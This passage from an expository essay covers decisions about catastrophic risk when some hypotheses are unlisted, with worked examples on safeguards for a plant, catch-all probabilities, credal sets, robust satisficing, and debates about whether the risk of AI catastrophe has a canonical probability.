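One thorough search is therefore more informative than five weak ones. The figures in the last column also hold only if the searches fail for separate reasons. Suppose that half of the ways a route could be missing can't be detected by any searcher, because all the searchers have the same training or instruments. Then no number of fruitless searches can bring the 30% below about 18%.

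Physicists at CERN searched for disturbances for years, but found the one caused by trains only after they improved their monitoring of the magnetic field. Their earlier failure to find it was therefore poor evidence that nothing was wrong. Agreement between researchers can also mislead. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one accepted today. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time tend to agree better than results published further apart, which suggests that researchers share either expectations or methods.

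An analyst can measure $d$ instead of guessing it. She could give reviewers the drawings of a plant without its list of known accident routes, and count how many of the routes they rediscover. If they find six out of ten, $d$ is about 60% for routes of that sort. A software company can do the same by planting faults in its own system before an inspection. If the inspectors find none of the planted faults, their report that the system has no faults is very weak evidence.

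An analyst can estimate how many routes to catastrophe are missing by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all routes, the total is 15/0.6, or 25. The teams found 23 between them, so about two are missing.

This calculation, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that every route is equally easy to find and that the teams don't share blind spots. If there are ten more routes that neither team could have recognised, the lists and their overlap stay the same, and the estimate is still two. The planted faults have a similar weakness, because somebody had to think of them to plant them. Both tests can expose a careless search and give a fair idea of how many ordinary faults remain, but they can't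 measure how well anyone would find a kind of danger that nobody has ever recognised.

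## How can one decide when unlisted hypotheses have no agreed probability?

Suppose a regulator can defend a probability for "something else" but has no idea how dangerous it would be. She can still put limits on the total risk. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe if a listed hypothesis is true, $e$ the probability of the catch-all, and $x$ the risk of catastrophe if the catch-all is true. As in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments, the total risk is $(1-e)\,p + e\,x$. Since $x$ must lie between 0 and 1, the total lies between

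$$(1-e)\,p \quad\text{and}\quad (1-e)\,p + e$$

With an $e$ of 1% and a $p$ of 1 in a million, that range runs from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 100. Its width is $e$ whatever $p$ is, so more research on the listed threats hardly helps. Halving $p$, for example, leaves the upper end at about 1 in 100. If she can say only that $e$ is at most 1%, the limits stay the same. If $e$ could be anything up to 1, as Barnard allowed, the range would run from 0 to 1 and she would learn nothing from it.

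Evidence about $x$ narrows the range. If she can show that an unlisted fault would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the upper end falls to about 11 in a million. If these are constant yearly risks, 50 years without a catastrophe also lower the upper end, to about 74 in a million. A technology that is a month old has too short a record to narrow the range this way.

### Sets of probabilities

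One can represent the regulator's opinion as a set of probability distributions, one for each value of $x$ that her evidence leaves open. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) reports a common metaphor for such a set, a "credal committee" whose members each have a definite degree of belief in every proposition. The members of the regulator's committee agree about the listed threats but disagree about $x$, so almost all the spread in their risk estimates comes from the catch-all.

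Having such a set is different from thinking every value of $x$ equally likely, which would make the average $x$ 50% and give a single total risk of about 0.5%. Philosophers who favour sets, such as James Joyce, hold that incomplete evidence often calls for an equally incomplete opinion, so that even a perfectly rational person would have no single number.

### The argument that some probabilities are not canonical

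A wide range might only mean that the regulator needs more data. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from 2026, argues that for some catastrophes more data won't settle the matter. A probability is "canonical", in the essay's terms, if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at about the same value given the evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth qualifies, because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and routine observations bear on it directly. The chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't, according to the essay, for these reasons:

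1. Years without a catastrophe fit high-risk and low-risk models about equally well, so they barely change the odds.
2. The priors therefore decide the result. If simpler models get higher priors, the result depends on which concepts a framework treats as basic, because these determine which models look simple.
3. Averaging over many models doesn't help, because switching frameworks changes the weights of whole groups of models at once.
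4. New evidence needn't bring the frameworks together, because they can disagree about which way it points.
5. For some catastrophes, people can't agree on a usable definition of the event.

The essay measures a model's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the model's prior probability. Suppose high-risk models put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and low-risk models put it at 1%. In one framework the high-risk models are 10 bits simpler, and in another they are 10 bits more complex. If the evidence can change the odds between the two kinds of model by at most a factor of 2, someone using the first framework will estimate the chance of catastrophe at 49.9% or more, and someone using the second will estimate it at 1.1% or less.

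But nothing shows that real frameworks differ by 10 bits. The theorem behind this step only sets an upper limit on the difference between the two program lengths, equal to the length of a program that translates between the languages. Actual differences may be far smaller. With a difference of one bit each way and no evidence, the two estimates would be 34% and 17%.

The essay's first step, that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't outweigh the priors, is also too strong. Under a model with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the probability of a thousand years without one is about 1 in 23,000, so those years would be strong evidence against that model. The step works only for models in which the danger comes later, for instance once AI systems pass some level of ability.

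Another objection is that rival frameworks also make claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can test today. Astronomers on a planet that had never suffered an impact could still predict the damage from an approaching rock the size of the Moon, using physics learned from other phenomena. The essay accepts such reasoning where people agree on the mechanism, but says they don't agree on it for AI. The essay's mathematics can't show whether testing the claims separately could bring people to agree, because that is an empirical question.

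For the fourth step, the essay gives the hypothetical example of a new AI model that finds many unknown security flaws. One person takes this as a sign that AI abilities are growing faster than control over them, and another as a warning that will prompt regulation. The essay models the gap between them as a random walk. Suppose the gap starts at 10 bits and each observation changes it by one bit. If 40% of observations widen the gap, it closes after an average of 50 observations. If 49% widen it, the average is 500. If 60% widen it, there is a 98% chance that it never closes. The calculation treats this percentage as fixed, although someone whose forecasts keep failing has a reason to change frameworks.

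An analyst can confirm a core melt in a finite simulation, but not a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because no finite simulation can show that recovery will never happen. She could instead estimate the chance that a billion people die within five years, an outcome anyone could check, but that is a different risk.

The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on what seeing it would mean. For example, sustained transmission between humans must come before a pandemic of a new virus. If such an event has a 30% chance each year under high-risk models and 3% under low-risk models, five years without it favour the low-risk models by about 5 to 1. This works only for routes to catastrophe that include the agreed event, and an unlisted route might not.

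### The Bayesian reply

Writing about climate policy, the philosopher John Broome advises people to keep maximising expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad). A regulator who refuses to put a number on $x$ still has to act, and her action favours some values of $x$ over others.

Suppose that a catastrophe at a plant would cost \$100 billion and that the listed hypotheses contribute a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of \$100 million a year. The regulator can require one of two safeguards. A targeted one costs \$20 million a year and removes 90% of the listed risk, but does nothing about unlisted threats. A general one costs \$10 million and removes 40% of both. With an $e$ of 1%, the expected yearly costs, including the safeguard, are:

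| Risk of catastrophe if "something else" is true ($x$) | No safeguard | Targeted | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$100 million | \$30 million | \$70 million |
| 1% | \$110 million | \$40 million | \$76 million |
| 10% | \$200 million | \$130 million | \$130 million |
| 100% | \$1,100 million | \$1,030 million | \$670 million |

The safeguards are equally good when $x$ is 10%. If she requires the targeted one, she is acting as if $x$ were below 10%, even if she hasn't said so.

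A defender of sets can answer that her choice shows only which side of a threshold she places $x$ on, and that she may have picked without any opinion about $x$. DiGiovanni (2026) similarly argues in *Cluelessness* that being forced to choose doesn't tell us whether we have a reason to choose one option over the other.

The Bayesian reply is stronger when there are several choices. Suppose she pays \$10 million for the general safeguard at one plant and then refuses to pay \$5 million for it at an identical plant. No value of $x$ justifies both decisions. She could avoid this by using a single value of $x$, but also by remembering her first decision and sticking to it. The reply is therefore a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't help her choose between an $x$ of 1% and an $x$ of 20%.

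### Three rules for choosing a safeguard

If the regulator maximises expected value with a guessed $x$ of 1%, she should require the targeted safeguard, which is \$36 million a year cheaper. With a guess of 20%, the general one is \$40 million cheaper. The calculation is easy to check, but it gives her guess the same weight as a probability based on long experience. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry behind the search for other rules is that the best policy on one's best guess may be catastrophic in expectation on other probabilities that the evidence allows.

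Maximizing expected value also leads to absurd decisions when somebody describes a large enough loss. Suppose a visitor claims, without evidence, that an unlisted accident could cost a thousand times as much as the catastrophe in the table, and the regulator assigns this a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The expected loss rises by \$100 billion a year, and the general safeguard becomes worth about \$40 billion a year.

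She could instead compare the options by their worst expected result across the set. Both safeguards do worst when $x$ is 100%, and the general one then has a far lower expected cost. Choosing it seems reasonable at a price of \$10 million, but the rule would still select it at \$360 million a year. At that price, her expected cost would be \$426 million instead of \$40 million if $x$ were really 1%. An $x$ of 100% also means that any unlisted fault causes a catastrophe every year, which the plant's survival has already ruled out, so she should remove such values from the set before applying the rule.

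A cruder version ignores probabilities and compares only the worst possible outcomes. A catastrophe could still happen with either safeguard, so the worst outcome of installing one is a loss of \$100 billion plus the price of the safeguard. Installing nothing is therefore the best choice under this rule.

Other rules for sets of distributions are less extreme but less helpful. One permits any option that is best under at least one distribution. It rules out installing nothing, which costs \$70 million more than the targeted safeguard at every value of $x$, but it permits either safeguard. Another permits only an option that is best under every distribution, and no option in the table meets that requirement.

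A third approach is to decide what outcome would be good enough and seek the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this robust satisficing. If the regulator accepts any expected cost up to \$200 million a year, the targeted safeguard is good enough for any $x$ up to 17%, and the general one for any $x$ up to about 22%. If she accepts only \$100 million, the targeted safeguard does better, because its limit is 7% and the general one's is 5%.

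This rule can go wrong because it ignores how badly a plan fails. A plan might cost \$200 million a year for any $x$ up to 25% and \$50 billion for any higher value. With a limit of \$200 million, the rule would rank this plan above both safeguards.

Which range is "widest" also depends on the scale. Values of $x$ below 1% make up a hundredth of an even scale from 0 to 1, but half of a scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1 that treats each factor of ten equally. Measuring the range therefore looks much like assigning probabilities to the values of $x$. Savage had objected that anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them into a single number, which is what the regulator was trying to avoid.

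Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an answer based on Joyce's view that no distribution in the set is the correct one. If that view is right, the size of a part of the set isn't the probability that the correct distribution lies there. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and it fails if the range consists of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is real. The difficulty doesn't arise for the two safeguards, because one is good enough for every value for which the other is.

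Counting the distributions on which an option is good enough still has an advantage over counting those on which it is best. Suppose the general safeguard is best on 60% of the distributions and the targeted one on 40%. If a second, almost identical general safeguard becomes available, the two may be best on 30% each, and the targeted one then wins. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. Counting the distributions on which an option is good enough avoids this problem, because both general safeguards can be good enough on the same distributions.

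Analysts apply these ideas using computer simulations. In a climate policy study described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did best if both large climate damage and departures from standard economic theory were at least moderately likely. In the method's last step, analysts search for assumptions under which the recommended policy fails. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* uses an example about flood walls to show that early results can also suggest options nobody had considered, such as a new layout for the wall.

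But the simulated futures contain only the factors that somebody programmed. A plan that works in many known futures may be more likely to work in unknown ones, though Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure they endorse this argument. The argument is more convincing when there is a physical reason to expect the plan to work, as with the portable pumps at American reactors, which work no matter what cut the power.

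### Choosing while expecting to learn of new possibilities

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson consider someone who knows that her list of possibilities is incomplete and expects to think of more later. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it anywhere near the scale needed, and most of its side effects are unknown.

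A policymaker might prefer geoengineering under every possibility on her list and still reject it. Suppose the listed possibilities have a total probability of 90%, and geoengineering is 10 units better than the alternative under each. The remaining 10% goes to a catch-all, "something else". If geoengineering is more than 90 units worse under the catch-all, it has the lower expected value. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that this kind of caution is compatible with maximising expected value. They also think she can base her judgement of the catch-all on experience, such as the unforeseen harms of earlier technologies.

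They also propose a consistency requirement. If she expects to change only by becoming aware of more possibilities, her probabilities now should equal the average of those she expects to have later. For example, if she thinks a year of research is equally likely to lead her to a yearly risk of 2 in 10,000 or 10 in 10,000, she should put it at 6 in 10,000 today. Otherwise she would be ignoring the opinion of someone just like herself but more aware, and a bookmaker could offer her a series of bets that she considers fair but that are certain to lose her money. Unlike reverse Bayesianism, the requirement doesn't force her to keep the old ratios.

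A similar requirement applies to preferences. If she prefers geoengineering now but predicts that she will reject it once she knows of more possibilities, she should be willing to pay to stop herself from backing out later. Steele and Stefánsson think this could be irrational, because she would be paying to have the decision made with less information.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, use the same idea to value an outcome one can't yet describe, such as what it would be like to become a parent. In the simplest case, its value now is the average of the values one might give it later:

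$$v(o) = \sum_i P(v_i^+)\,v_i^+(o)$$

Here $o$ is the outcome and each $v_i^+$ is a way one might value things after becoming more aware. They concede that this approach may rarely apply, because a person must be able to say what her later opinions might be. For example, a regulator who has no idea what she will think in a year can't calculate the sum.

### Does unawareness leave altruists without guidance?

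DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, reaches a more radical conclusion. He is concerned with people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. In DiGiovanni's later summary, the argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, one needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
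2. If one's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, one has no such reason in either direction.
3. For any two actions, our understanding of the consequences is that coarse.

He supports the third premise by pointing out that the largest effects may depend on developments nobody has observed, such as superintelligent AI and space colonisation, and that new discoveries have repeatedly reversed altruists' views about what helps. He gives each action a range of expected values. On his view, one action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every plausible way of making those values precise.

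The regulator can still make one comparison of this kind, since the targeted safeguard beats no safeguard at every $x$. But the table assumes that the safeguard can't cause accidents. If it added an unlisted risk of 7 in 10,000 a year, its advantage would disappear. DiGiovanni in effect claims that one can never rule out such reversals when all consequences everywhere count. He exempts decisions where people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success. He also accepts that other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

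William MacAskill and Nate Soares argue that the good and bad effects we are unaware of cancel out in expectation, because we don't know whether they are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni replies that this ignorance doesn't make the two sides exactly equal, and that discovering a new effect would make them unequal. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because Steele and Stefánsson's principle allows someone to judge the two sides equal today while expecting to judge them unequal tomorrow, as long as the possible shifts average out to zero.

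Critics ask why the argument doesn't also apply to everyday decisions, which involve coarse models and unforeseen effects too. DiGiovanni answers that understanding becomes too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is sensible, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

In another reply, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that the first premise is about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, which one may be able to work out indirectly. A patient who can't weigh the effects of an operation herself can still have good reason to expect that a specialist would recommend it. But she has evidence of what specialists usually recommend, while nobody has a record of verdicts from someone who can see all the consequences of an action.

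The argument is most persuasive for claims about the whole future. A regulator trying to prevent core melts over the next twenty years faces a narrower question and has more evidence, though she still can't say what $x$ is.

### Paying to search, and the cost of waiting

The regulator and her critics may agree about what to do next even if they disagree about $x$. Suppose they all accept that $x$ is either 1% or 40%, but they disagree about the probability $q$ that it is 40%. A \$1 million search would reveal the true value of $x$ before she chooses a safeguard for the coming year.

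If $q$ is below about 23%, she would choose the targeted safeguard without a search. Learning that $x$ is 40% would make her switch, which lowers the expected cost by \$120 million, so the search is worth $120q$ million dollars. If $q$ is above 23%, she would choose the general safeguard without a search, and learning that $x$ is 1% would save \$36 million. The search therefore pays for itself at any $q$ between about 1% and 97%. If the search would miss the danger half the time, this range shrinks to roughly 2% to 36%, which still covers widely differing estimates of $q$.

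A search can also be worth more than this, because finding a specific fault may let engineers fix it. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economist John Quiggin in which becoming aware of new possibilities is worth more to more risk-averse people.

The search is valuable only if the regulator can act on the result. If she has signed a ten-year contract for the targeted safeguard, learning that $x$ is 40% may come too late to help, which is a reason to pay extra for a one-year contract. Similarly, DiGiovanni mentions that altruists who accept much of his argument could save their resources until the situation is clearer.

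She would do better to install the targeted safeguard now and search while it operates, keeping the option to switch if necessary. If the plant instead runs without any safeguard during a year-long search, the delay costs \$70 million compared with using the targeted one. With a $q$ of 20%, that is nearly three times what the search is worth for one year's decision.

Sometimes no interim measure is available and delay is itself dangerous. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, Nick Bostrom compares building AI with human-level general abilities to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that because everyone alive today will die if nothing changes, even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth accepting for the chance of much longer lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because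 they hope it will make them immortal.

The surgery comparison makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose an operation has a 20% chance of killing the patient today and would have a 15% chance after another year of research. If the disease kills 3% of patients a year, waiting raises the chance of surviving both the wait and the operation from 80% to about 82%. If it kills 10% a year, waiting lowers that chance to about 77%. Even with the milder disease, the patient should stop waiting once another year of research would lower the operation's risk by only a percentage point or so.

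For a whole society, the answer also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom's argument, as the essay summarises it, is about the lives of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations will give extinction more weight and accept a longer delay. But delay also has unlisted dangers. A regulator who closes the plant while she searches has to consider what will replace its electricity, and her list of what could go wrong with the replacement may be no more complete than her list for the plant.
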